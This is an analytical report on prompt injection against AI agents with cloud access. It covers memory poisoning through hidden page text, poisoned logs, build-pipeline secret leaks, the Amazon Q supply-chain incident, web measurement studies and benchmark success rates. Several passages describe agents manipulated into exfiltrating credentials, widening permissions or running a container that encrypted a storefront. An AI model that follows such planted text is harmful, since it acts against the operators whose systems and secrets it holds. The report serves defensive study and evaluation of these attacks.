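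Unit 42 ran these tests with Bedrock's optional protections off. When it turned on the prompt-attack filter in Bedrock Guardrails, a guardrail classifier that AWS supplies, the filter stopped every attack. Unit 42 reported no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. The result is encouraging for customers who use the filter, but the researchers had written their messages for an application without one. An adaptive attack, designed to get past a known defence, would be a harder test.

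### A package name that became a command

In September 2026, BeyondTrust, a company that sells tools for controlling privileged access, disclosed two AgentCore flaws of a type much older than prompt injection. AgentCore's software development kit (SDK), the library developers use to build agents, includes a helper that installs software packages in a code interpreter. The helper put the package's name into a command line. According to *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026), a specially written name could make the interpreter run an attacker's commands, which could then read the temporary credentials of the interpreter's execution role.

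AWS needed two attempts to fix this. *A Package Name Was All It Took to Reach an AI Agent's* (Smith, 2026) reports that the helper originally rejected names containing certain characters, but its list of forbidden characters was incomplete. In April 2026 AWS replaced the list with a pattern that names had to match. Sergio Garcia, the BeyondTrust researcher who had found the flaw, then discovered that the pattern was too permissive in one place. The July version tightened the pattern and quotes each name, so that the command line treats it as text whatever it contains. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection in a similar way.

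AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), the bulletin on the first flaw, appeared on 17 June, about two months after the fix. It stressed a different danger, that a malicious name could make the installer fetch packages from an outsider's server. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), published on 23 July, covers the second flaw. In both bulletins, AWS tells customers to upgrade and to patch any modified copies of the code, because a library fix reaches an application only when someone installs it. AWS advises customers who can't upgrade not to pass the helper untrusted names, and the July bulletin extends this advice to model-generated names.

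Credentials were at risk only if an attacker could influence the package name, the SDK was a vulnerable version, and the customer had set up a custom code interpreter with an execution role attached. The attack exposed credentials available inside the interpreter's virtual machine without breaking the machine's isolation. Unit 42 had earlier found a way to get data out of the interpreter's sandbox through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. BeyondTrust also noted that an attacker's activity could look like normal application traffic in AWS's logs.

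Prompt injection is only one way to satisfy the first condition. The malicious package name might come from a user, from untrusted content that an agent has processed, or from the list of required packages in an untrusted repository. The last source is particularly awkward because the attacker wouldn't have to persuade the model to do anything strange. An agent that installs a project's listed requirements is doing what the developer asked, and the bug turned a package name in that list into a command.

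### Text planted on a page or in a log

Unit 42 has also demonstrated an attack in which the attacker has no access to the system and a legitimate user unwittingly brings in the injected text. The researchers used Amazon Bedrock Agents to build a travel assistant that could book and cancel trips and read websites. The attacker persuades a user to give the assistant a link to a page containing text that the user can't see. The assistant's reply about the page looks normal.

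The attack corrupts the assistant's memory at the end of the session, when a model summarises the conversation for later use. The prompt for this task uses markup to show where the conversation begins and ends. The page imitated that markup, so some of its text seemed to lie outside the conversation, among the platform's own instructions. The summary covered the user's goals and the assistant's actions, but it also included the attacker's instructions under a made-up topic. Bedrock places saved summaries among the system instructions of later sessions, where they carry more weight than in an ordinary message. When the user returned several days later to book another trip, the assistant made the booking and also sent the details to the attacker through its tool for reading web pages. Developers can keep such memories for up to 365 days.

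This attack relied almost entirely on injection. No cloud role was too broad, and Unit 42 had given every user a separate memory, so the attack exposed only the person who supplied the link. The attacker did benefit from the assistant's ability to visit websites the attacker controlled and from Bedrock Guardrails being off. Amazon's representatives told Unit 42 that turning on Guardrails with its prompt-attack policy is an easy and effective remedy. Unit 42 also recommends Bedrock's default pre-processing step, in which a model judges whether the user's input is safe. That step may offer less protection than it appears to, because the user's input in this attack was just a link, and the malicious text arrived afterwards.

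Memory poisoning is not unique to one travel bot. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that it was among four different attacks on agents that four research teams published within ten days in July 2026.

The clearest case involving logs is an attack on Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for people who run systems on its cloud, which the security company Tenable reported in 2025. An outsider could send a request containing text of their choice to a customer's public service, and the logs would record that text. When an engineer later asked the assistant to explain the log entry, the model read the outsider's text as well. Tenable got the assistant to show the engineer a phishing link. Tenable also described how injected text might make the assistant look up the customer's cloud resources and put the results in a link, so that clicking it would send the information out.

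The attack required no mistake by the customer, who had only logged requests to a public service. Google stopped displaying clickable links in the assistant's log summaries and added some further hardening. This blocks the route Tenable used, but the assistant still has to read the logs. The attack was much milder than the one on the imaginary shop, because an engineer had to ask about the right entry and then click, and the assistant didn't change anything on the platform.

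Straiker, another vendor of security for AI agents, has staged an attack much closer to the shop's outage. It targeted an agent built on Amazon Bedrock with permission to repair a storefront's infrastructure, and delivered the injected text in a single web request. As part of its supposed repair, the agent ran a container that escaped onto the host machine, encrypted the application's files and replaced the storefront with a ransom page. The agent then tried to restore the site, but the attack withstood its attempts for 20 minutes.

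Straiker attributes the weakness to the agent's design, not to Bedrock or the model, and stresses that the attack exploited no software vulnerability. If so, the container must have had enough privileges to escape its isolation, which it would not have had in a well-configured system. The injected text led the agent to run the container, and the configuration then allowed control of the host.

A demonstration like this shows that a chain of events is possible, and it can reveal a connection nobody had considered, such as a repair agent fighting an attacker it had let in. But the vendor chooses the permissions, the model and the injected text, and has an incentive to publish the run that worked. An operator can't learn from the result how many attempts came before it or whether real repair agents have comparable permissions. The demonstration would be more informative if the vendor also published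 what happened when the agent had a narrower role. Unit 42 published this kind of comparison for a filter when it repeated its attacks on a group of agents with Guardrails on.

### Agents in build pipelines

A build pipeline is an automated system that tests software, and often deploys it, whenever a developer proposes a change. Pipelines are attractive targets because they hold secrets such as passwords and API keys. Developers have begun to run coding agents inside them, for instance to review proposed changes or answer bug reports. On a public project, strangers can therefore write to an agent running in the same pipeline that holds the project's secrets.

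Microsoft's threat intelligence team reported on 5 June that the Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent in pipelines on the code-hosting site GitHub, could expose secrets when it processed untrusted content (Microsoft, 2026). That content could arrive in a bug report, a comment or the description of a proposed change. A manipulated agent could then read sensitive data from the environment of the machine running the pipeline, including the project's Anthropic API key. Anthropic fixed the problem in Claude Code 2.1.128 on 5 May, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft Warns Claude Code GitHub Action Could Leak CI/CD Secrets*.

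Unlike in AgentCorruption, the attacker here is a stranger whose bug report the agent reads, and the legitimate user is the project that installed the agent, so this is indirect injection from the start. The attack also relied on the way pipelines commonly pass secrets to their programs, through environment variables. Microsoft competes with Anthropic and owns GitHub, but Anthropic issued a fix, which is stronger confirmation than a vendor's demonstration usually gets.

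The damage from a leak would depend on which other credentials the pipeline holds. With only the Anthropic key, a thief could use Anthropic's models at the project's expense. Many pipelines also hold credentials for deploying software to a cloud platform. If the agent could read those too, a stranger could get into the production account by filing a bug report, even though the project had never given the agent a cloud tool.

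## Has it happened outside research?

People have planted instructions for AI agents on thousands of public web pages, and in July 2025 a hacker got such instructions into a released Amazon product. But a news search in December 2026 found no confirmed case in which text that an agent read during its work led to unauthorised cloud API calls against a victim. Such a case may still have happened, since a victim might not notice it or choose not to disclose it.

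### The Amazon Q incident

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant available as an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025, Amazon released version 1.84.0 of the extension with a stranger's prompt inside it. According to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the prompt contained instructions to return the computer almost to its factory state and to delete files and cloud resources. A coding agent can often use the cloud credentials stored on a developer's machine, so the damage could have spread well beyond one laptop.

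The hacker claimed to have submitted a pull request, which is a proposed change to the extension's public source code, and to have planted the malicious code afterwards. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the incident to a GitHub token, a key that lets software act on a code repository. The extension's build pipeline held the token, which had broader permissions than it should have had. The hacker used it to add code to the repository, and the release process automatically included that code in the next version.

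AWS says a syntax error prevented the code from executing. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, an entry for the flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, the added code did start whenever the editor launched the extension, but the error stopped it from calling the command-line version of Amazon Q, which was supposed to carry out the prompt. The attack failed before it reached a model, so it is unknown whether the model would have followed the prompt. The hacker, who wanted to expose what they called Amazon's AI "security theater", said they could have done much more damage with the access they had.

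AWS's account of the incident changed within two days. In the first version of its bulletin, which thenote.app preserves under the same title, AWS described an "attempted" code modification and said that it had not affected any production services or end users. In the 25 July version, AWS acknowledged that the malicious code had gone out with the extension but maintained that it had changed nothing in any customer's environment. AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code, released version 1.85.0 and withdrew version 1.84.0. It also told customers to stop using all installed copies of 1.84.0, because they still contained the malicious code even if it couldn't run.

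The hacker's prompt in this incident targeted cloud resources, but it arrived through the software supply chain, as part of the product. The incident was therefore not indirect injection, although people often cite it as a prompt injection attack on a cloud agent. Even a model that could perfectly separate its instructions from the contents of a file would have been at risk, because this prompt would have come from the assistant's own software. A narrower token would have helped, and so would a person checking what went into the release.

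Amazon Q was also vulnerable to indirect injection. In October 2025, AWS's bulletin *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) responded to a researcher's posts on the security blog Embrace The Red, not to an attack on a customer. The posts described prompt injection in Amazon Q and Kiro, another of Amazon's coding tools. The attack needed an open chat session and deliberate access to a malicious file, using commands that the tools could run without asking the user.

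### What people have planted on the web

Most counts of real injections come from web pages, which anyone can search. Unit 42 and Google published studies in March and April 2026. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, by Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), provides the best denominator for estimating how common injections are. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani for the security company Forcepoint, examines a handful of live pages in detail. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) instead measures prompts that the company's security products observed in use.

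| Source | What it searched | What it found | Aimed at cloud credentials or APIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion URLs from a public web archive, plus two services that scan internet-connected machines | 15,387 injections | No such category; four sought secrets of any kind |
| Unit 42 | Its own security telemetry, total not given | 12 described cases, and percentages for the whole set | None of the 12; no figure for the rest |
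| Google | Monthly web archives of 2–3 billion pages each | No count; a 32% rise in malicious injections over three months | No figure |
| Sewani | Forcepoint's telemetry, total not given | 10 pages | One sought an API key, with no cloud provider named |
| Check Point Research | Prompts observed by its products, total not given | Long malicious prompts near 1% of observed prompts in May 2026 | No figure |

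Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as demands that a model ignore its earlier instructions. Two reviewers checked the matches, with software grouping similar ones, and found that just under half were real injections. Of these, 12,075 came from the web archive Common Crawl, where they appeared on 9,676 pages, or about one URL in 124,000. The other 3,312 came from the two scanning services. The researchers retrieved only records that matched their phrases from those services, so they could not calculate a meaningful rate for them. Check Point Research repeats the study's headline figure of roughly 15,300 injections in 1.2 billion URLs, but that figure includes injections from all three sources and URLs from Common Crawl alone.

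Few of these injections look like attempts to break into anything. The largest group, of 8,894, is meant to make a model produce garbage or otherwise malfunction. A second group of 4,093 tells models not to reuse personal information or copyrighted text, and 3,096 injections are meant to expose bots, for instance by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a particular word. The groups can overlap. Website operators themselves placed about 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl data, often in parts of a page that human visitors never see.

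Only 13 of the 15,387 were meant to extract data, and nine of those were aimed at the model's system prompt. The other four were aimed at secrets, which could include cloud keys. Another 157 were meant to make an agent run commands. An order to delete cloud resources would presumably belong in this group, although the examples Khodayari and colleagues give concern databases and files. Even if these 157 and the four aimed at secrets had all targeted cloud platforms, they would make up about 1% of the total.

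Unit 42's findings are more worrying. Data destruction made up 14.2% of the intents in its telemetry, second only to irrelevant output at 28.6%. But Unit 42 doesn't say how many pages these percentages represent, and it grades severity by what an injection would do if it worked. One of its "critical" cases is a hidden instruction for an agent to delete its database. Another combines destructive commands with demands to stop scraping the site, so its author may mainly have wanted to keep bots away.

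The most elaborate case was a scam advertisement for military glasses, with 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a deployed ad checker. Attempts to get past AI moderation made up 9.5% of the total according to the article's text, but 5.5% according to its chart. The higher figure is probably right, because the chart's slices add up to nearly 100% only if it is used.

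The closest example to an attempt to steal cloud credentials is the page in Sewani's collection with instructions for an AI assistant to provide a secret API key. It also includes an instruction not to reveal a "flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking competition, so it may well be a puzzle. Only four of Sewani's ten pages are aimed at fraud, data destruction or API-key theft, although Check Point describes the whole collection that way. Of the other six, one is meant to send visitors to a particular website and another to get its author credited in summaries.

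The studies also overlap. A page that tells agents to send $5,000 through PayPal appears in both Unit 42's list and Sewani's, so adding the counts together would count it twice.

### Whether attempts are increasing

Google compared several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl. It searched for familiar injection phrases, had its Gemini model classify the matches by intent, and had people review the results. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the counts, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or several thousand. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the snapshots, which ranges from 2 to 3 billion pages. That variation alone could produce a rise of this size.

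Google found mostly pranks and experiments by individual website authors. It saw a small number of attempts to steal data, and few that used the more advanced techniques researchers published in 2025. It still expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are now more valuable targets and attackers can use agents of their own to cut costs. That forecast seems reasonable, but it is based more on attackers' incentives than on the 32% figure.

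Some of the injections the studies found are also fairly old. Khodayari and colleagues looked up their Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, about 66% already contained an injection.

Check Point reports a much steeper rise. Its detections of long malicious prompts grew about fivefold between March and May 2026, while those of short ones stayed roughly stable. Because long prompts are more typical of agents that read documents and web pages, Check Point Research infers that indirect injection is becoming an operational threat. This is plausible, but length is only indirect evidence of where the malicious text came from. Check Point also notes that ordinary prompts have grown longer as agents load more outside content. If its percentage is a share of all prompts, it would rise as long prompts became more common, even if the same proportion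 of long prompts were malicious. A detection also shows only that the product flagged some text, not that an agent followed it.

There are better signs that criminals are interested. In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for injecting instructions into AI agents. Payments are an obvious first target because they give a thief money directly, while stolen access to a cloud account still has to be turned into money. But the second report describes tools in development, not attacks on victims, and neither report is evidence that injected text has caused cloud API calls.

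### Incidents that belong to other categories

Several real incidents involving AI and a cloud platform are easy to mistake for prompt injection. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was involved in an AWS outage, but there was no attacker, and Amazon blamed misconfigured permissions. In November 2025, an intruder took over an AWS account with help from AI, but got in using exposed keys.

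The same goes for an intrusion that *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) described in July. According to the security company Sygnia, agentic AI let a lone attacker do in 72 hours what would normally take weeks. The AI was the attacker's own tool, so nobody had to trick it into working for an outsider.

Malware that modifies AI coding tools is harder to classify. Check Point Research describes a worm, found in real attacks, that planted itself inside Claude Code and other coding agents. It says such worms add MCP servers and steal API keys as they spread. The agents then load the attacker's material as part of their trusted setup, which resembles the persistence stage of a prompt injection attack. But by then the malware is already running on the developer's machine and can steal keys without going through a model. Like the Amazon Q incident,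 this is mainly a supply-chain problem.

### Why the public record is a poor guide

The studies of web pages would miss the attack that matters most here, because an agent that repairs a company's cloud systems mostly reads logs, tickets and private repositories, and none of these appear in Common Crawl. The archive also skips most social media and anything behind a login. A website could also show an injection only to AI agents and serve a harmless page to the crawler.

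Searching for known phrases also misses subtler attacks. Of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found, 99% openly tried to replace the model's task, partly because the researchers searched for phrases that do this. A false error report that recommends a broader permission, like the one in the imaginary shop's log, would contain none of those phrases. The researchers therefore call their total a lower bound, and it gives almost no indication of how common the subtler attacks are.

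Victims may also fail to recognise an attack because the agent's calls look authorised in the cloud platform's records. Check Point Research found a similar problem in intrusions where attackers used AI as a tool. In most of them, the attackers' own mistakes or the AI provider's monitoring revealed the AI's role, rather than anything the victim detected. A company that does work out what happened may have little reason to publish the details.

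Other features of the record make the threat look larger than it is. Articles that explain prompt injection contain the same phrases as real attacks, and Google found that most matches in a simple search were harmless material of this kind. Unit 42's article begins with an instruction to AI agents not to follow the examples in it. Careful researchers remove such pages by hand, but an automated detector may count them as attacks.

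The companies that publish most of these findings also sell protection against prompt injection, and they tend to claim more than their evidence supports. Unit 42 and Sewani both call the technique "actively weaponized". Sewani adds that every case ends in a real-world action, but the post documents only the text on the pages and no agent that acted on it. Some later articles also present vendor demonstrations as real incidents.

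To confirm a case, an investigator would need evidence of what the agent read, a record of the cloud API call that followed, and some reason to think that what it read caused the call. The studies of web pages have only the planted text, and a cloud platform's own records normally include only the call.

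## How often do these attacks succeed?

Published success rates for these attacks range from 0% to nearly 100%, and one study of operations agents includes rates of both 0% and 97%. The rate depends on the model, the agent's instructions, the wording of the planted text and the number of tries. No attacks on cloud agents have been publicly confirmed, so the figures come from laboratory tests, and most are for agents with no cloud permissions. LogJack, the benchmark of attacks through cloud logs, comes closest to the attacks this report covers.

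### Eight models reading poisoned logs

LogJack has 42 items, which Shah placed in real AWS resources among realistic text. They cover five categories: application logs, saved error reports, build pipeline output, records of API calls, and logs from small programs that the platform runs on demand. Ten items are harmless controls. The other 32 contain planted text meant to make the agent widen a permission, copy data out, change a configuration, create a resource or run the attacker's code.

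The agent had three tools for reading and two for issuing commands. The command tools recorded the model's commands without running them, and a trial ended at the first dangerous command or after eight turns. Shah tested eight models in April 2026 under three instructions. One allowed the agent to investigate and fix issues. Another added that it should report its findings and not execute any fixes, and the third ordered it to execute fixes directly. None warned it that outsiders might have written part of a log. Each model faced each attack five times under each instruction, for a total of 160 trials per instruction.

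Shah measures success in two ways. The hijack rate is the share of trials in which the first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word. The influence rate is the share of trials with any dangerous command, including one the model composed itself. In this table, the agent was allowed to make fixes unless a column heading says otherwise.

| Model | Hijack rate | Influence rate | Hijack rate when told not to fix | Dangerous commands on harmless controls |
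|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

The results for the two Claude models show why both measures are needed. Sonnet never ran a planted command, but in 31 of 160 trials it ran some other dangerous command. It issued none in 50 control trials with harmless logs, which supports Shah's view that the planted text influenced it. Opus issued dangerous commands slightly more often on harmless logs than under attack, so the planted text doesn't seem to have made them more frequent overall. But in 14 trials Opus ran exactly what the attacker had written. An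 operator has reason to worry about both models, but an attacker would prefer Opus, since a dangerous command that the model made up is unlikely to be the one the attacker needs.

This comparison is rough because the controls differ from the attack logs in more than the planted text. Some controls are reports of resolved incidents that list the repair steps, which may themselves lead a model to act.

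Stopping each trial at the first dangerous command may also understate how often Sonnet would run the planted one. In 31 trials, Sonnet ran a dangerous command of its own, which ended the trial before it could run the planted command. Noticing an attack did not reliably prevent harm. Sonnet flagged the planted text in 115 trials and Opus in 128, more than any other model, yet both still issued dangerous commands in more than 15% of trials.

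Telling the agent not to execute fixes worked well on every model except Llama, but it also prevents the agent from repairing anything. Ordering the agent to execute fixes had less consistent effects. On the six items that supplied code to run, GPT-4o ran the attacker's code in 28 of 30 trials, up from 22, while Llama's count fell from 29 to 19 for no obvious reason. Neither Claude model ran the code under any instruction, but the other six models did in some trials when they were allowed to make fixes.

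Shah gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 2.3% for Sonnet's hijack rate. That calculation treats all 160 trials as independent, but each text appears in five of them. GPT-4o's all-or-nothing results on two items suggest that trials with the same text tend to have the same outcome. If they always did, Sonnet's trials would amount to 32 independent observations, and the upper limit would be about 11%.

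Shah also ran guardrail classifiers over everything the agent read. The classifiers recorded verdicts but blocked nothing, so the rates in the table are for undefended agents. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield detected one of the 32 attacks, the most blatant one. Google's Model Armor detected none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI detected one and wrongly flagged a control. AWS's Bedrock Guardrails has no score because it doesn't inspect tool results. Unit 42 found that it stopped every attack typed into a chat, but that protection doesn't extend to attacks in tool results. Shah reports that the classifiers did detect the same texts without the log formatting, so the formatting was enough to hide them. Google replied to his report that guardrail bypasses are outside its reward programme "regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is".

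LogJack probably overstates the danger in some respects. Its tools accept any command, whereas many production agents can do much less, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024. It is lenient in another respect, because Shah wrote each attack in advance and used it unchanged against every model. An attacker who could revise the text after seeing Sonnet refuse it might do better than 0%.

### Blunt orders and plausible repairs

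The wording of the planted text can affect an attack's success more than the choice of model. The clearest evidence is the study of manipulated telemetry that Pasquini and colleagues first posted in August 2025. They tested agents on three simulated applications (a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service). For each application, they combined two agent designs, two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs: installing software from an attacker's source, downgrading a service to a version with known flaws, and weakening a security setting. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 180 trials.

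The attacker's software planted its false diagnoses through malformed requests, and in about 90% of trials the agent's final answer matched the attacker's repair. The researchers used a separate model, o4-mini, to check for matches, and found no mistakes in the 20 runs they reviewed by hand. The attack succeeded 96% of the time against GPT-4o and 84% against GPT-4.1. Pasquini and colleagues attribute the difference to the newer model being better at spotting log entries that make no sense. The success rate was 97% on the social network but 82% on the hotel service, where outsiders could get text only into recorded web addresses, and the encoding of those addresses garbled it.

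The researchers then replaced the false diagnosis with ten standard prompt injections from public sources, added the same harmful repair to each, and ran each three times. They used the social network, GPT-4o and the simpler agent design, the easiest combination to attack in the earlier tests, and turned off the model's external safeguards. None of the attacks succeeded. The agent called the text malicious in just over half of the runs and ignored it in most of the others. So a team could test its agent with well-known injections, find that none succeed, and still have an agent that is almost defenceless against a plausible error message.

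The 90% figure comes from tests in which the applications had no real fault. The attacker's own flood of errors set off the alert that started the agent, so there was no true diagnosis for the agent to reach instead of the false one. This is realistic when an attacker sets off the alert, but the rate might be lower during a real outage with a discoverable cause. The attack was tailored to each application but not to the model or to a defence, and each trial counted as one attempt.

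Shayoni and colleagues found a similar difference in NetInjectBench, which has 40 scenarios with weak attacks and 40 with strong ones. The weak attacks openly tell the agent to break the rules, while the strong attacks rely on false approvals and other claims of authority. Three small open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, chose an unsafe action in 67.5% of weak attacks and 97.5% of strong ones. On 40 harmless scenarios, they did so less than 2% of the time, so the attacks caused the failures.

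The benchmark is also useful for comparing defences under identical conditions:

| Defence | Unsafe actions, weak attacks | Unsafe actions, strong attacks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% | 82.5% |
| A warning in the prompt | 13.5% | 37.8% | 25.6% |
| The warning repeated after the untrusted text | 10.8% | 32.5% | 21.7% |
| Markers around the untrusted text | 8.3% | 28.3% | 18.3% |
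| A second call to the model, which judges the action without seeing the text | 5.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| A ban on the tool that changes configurations | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| A check against trusted approval records | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The averages hide large differences between models. With the warning in the prompt, Llama3.1-8B chose an unsafe action in under 4% of attacks, but Qwen2.5-7B still did so in 64%. An operator who switches models can't assume that a tested warning will keep working.

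The ban on configuration changes scored well but would be a poor defence in practice, because it also blocked all 30 trials in which the change had genuine approval. It didn't stop the 12 attacks that sought a map of the internal network either, since reading the map requires a different tool. The check against approval records let the approved changes through and stopped all 240 attacks. That result follows almost directly from the design, since no attack came with a matching record and the attackers couldn't create one. It shows that the check works if the records are sound, but the trials didn't test tampering with the records.

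The 82.5% doesn't measure the rate for current cloud agents. The models are small and several generations old, the text is invented, and each trial is one tool call with the randomness in the model's output turned off. The attacks were fixed here too, with one attempt per scenario.

More recent evidence suggests that stronger models still resist injected instructions better than injected false information. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 obeyed injected instructions in only 0.2% of 935 attacks, but acted on injected false data in 49.1% of 108 attacks. These agents worked in simulated email, banking and similar settings, and had no cloud role. Still, the result is a reason to check which kind of attack any low success rate measures.

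### Figures for newer models

Model makers now report injection tests in system cards, which they publish with new models. Anthropic's are the most detailed of those considered here. VentureBeat reported the results for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives figures for Opus 4.7 on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder reported results for Opus 5 and several other models on a Gray Swan test of indirect injection. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, took the coding results from Claude Fable 5's card.

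| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
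| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan, Agent Red Teaming | 1 | about 0.1% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan, Agent Red Teaming | 100, adaptive | 5–6% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | 2.8% | The Decoder |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | 2.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
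| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 per scenario, adaptive | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario, adaptive | 0.41% | Digital Applied |

Newer models did better on tests that were given to several models. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 scenarios with browser agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. None of these figures covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which are among the strongest public models as of December 2026.

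Progress on one kind of task may not carry over to another. Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts in a coding environment, failed about one time in six on the first attempt in a graphical interface, and ran the planted command in 8.8% of Shah's log trials. The tests differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but none of these figures can be treated as the general success rate of attacks on the model. An agent that repairs cloud systems works with long logs, broad tools and a request to fix something. Of the tests described here, only LogJack comes close to that combination, and the newest Claude models Shah tested were from the 4.6 generation.

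Even when no attack succeeds in a test, the true success rate may also be above zero. With no successes in 129 scenarios, the method Shah uses gives an upper limit of about 2.8%. That limit assumes the scenarios are a random sample of what attackers will try, and nobody can draw such a sample because attackers choose their texts after seeing what fails.

Another reason for caution is that Anthropic decides which tests to include in its system cards. Gray Swan's benchmarks come from outside the company, but Anthropic published these results itself. The figures are still much better than a bare assurance that a model is safe, particularly when they include the number of attempts.

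### Twenty-four out of twenty-five

One of the most successful prompts got Claude to send the AWS credentials on a user's machine to an outside address in 24 of the 25 times Anthropic ran it. In February 2026, during a controlled exercise inside Anthropic, a researcher sent an employee the prompt in a phishing email and asked them to paste it into Claude Code. The email looked like a colleague's request for help, and the prompt read like routine setup instructions, with sending the credentials as one of the steps.

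This was a fixed attack, repeated without changes. It was also a direct injection, because the text came from the agent's own user, who had been tricked. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences depend on the user's intent, so a classifier has nothing unusual to detect when the user submits the instruction. It adds that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. The 96% therefore can't be compared with the low rates for indirect injection, and it doesn't include the chance that an employee falls for the email.

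The two kinds of injection turned out to be hard to keep separate. When the team posted the working prompt in Slack, the company's chat system, to discuss it, somebody pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so the prompt was now in an untrusted data channel. The team added a distinctive marker to the thread so it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### What repetition does to a small number

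An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

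Under these assumptions, an attacker with 100 tries would probably succeed against a model that resists 99% of attempts. If the agent reads the logs of a public website, those tries may take no more than 100 web requests. Shah's upper limit of 2.3% per attempt for Sonnet would allow up to a 90% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts.

The formula also shows why it matters whether a success rate counts attempts or scenarios. If 0.41% of individual attempts against Fable 5 succeeded, 200 independent attempts on one target would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. If attackers instead succeeded in 0.41% of scenarios after using all 200 attempts, their chance against a given target would be 0.41%.

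Real attempts are not independent, though. Opus 4.6's results in the graphical interface show how far off the formula can be. At 17.8% per attempt, eight independent attempts would have been enough to reach a 79% chance of success, and 200 would have made success practically certain. In the actual test, the rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. Some scenarios evidently gave way quickly, while others held out to the end. (The figures of 78.6% and 57.1% are what 11 and 8 out of 14 would give, so the test may have used only 14 scenarios.)

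Such differences always make the result lower than the formula predicts. If attempts succeed 2% of the time against half of all targets and never against the other half, the average success rate is 1%. After 100 attempts per target, the attacker has broken into about 43% of the targets, while the formula predicts 63% from the average. In the extreme case, every attempt succeeds against one target in a hundred and none succeed against the rest, so the attacker has still broken into only 1% of targets after a million attempts. Repeating an identical text also doesn't help if the model's output has no randomness, as in NetInjectBench.

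Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who sees why one text failed can write a better one. The hundredth attempt may therefore be far more likely to succeed than the first. Opus 4.7's figures don't show which effect was stronger. If each attempt had exactly a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries would be about 10%. The measured rate was 5–6%, but the 0.1% is rounded, and a true rate of 0.06% would produce the measured result even with independent attempts.

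Attackers differ in how much they can learn from each attempt. Someone attacking a chatbot sees each reply, but an outsider who plants text in a company's logs may not know whether the agent read, ignored or reported it unless something visible from outside changes. The outsider could practise on a copy if the model is publicly available and the company's setup is easy to guess. Failed attempts can also reveal the attack. In the telemetry study, agents that recognised a standard injection also proposed countermeasures, and an operator who acted on such a report could stop further attempts.

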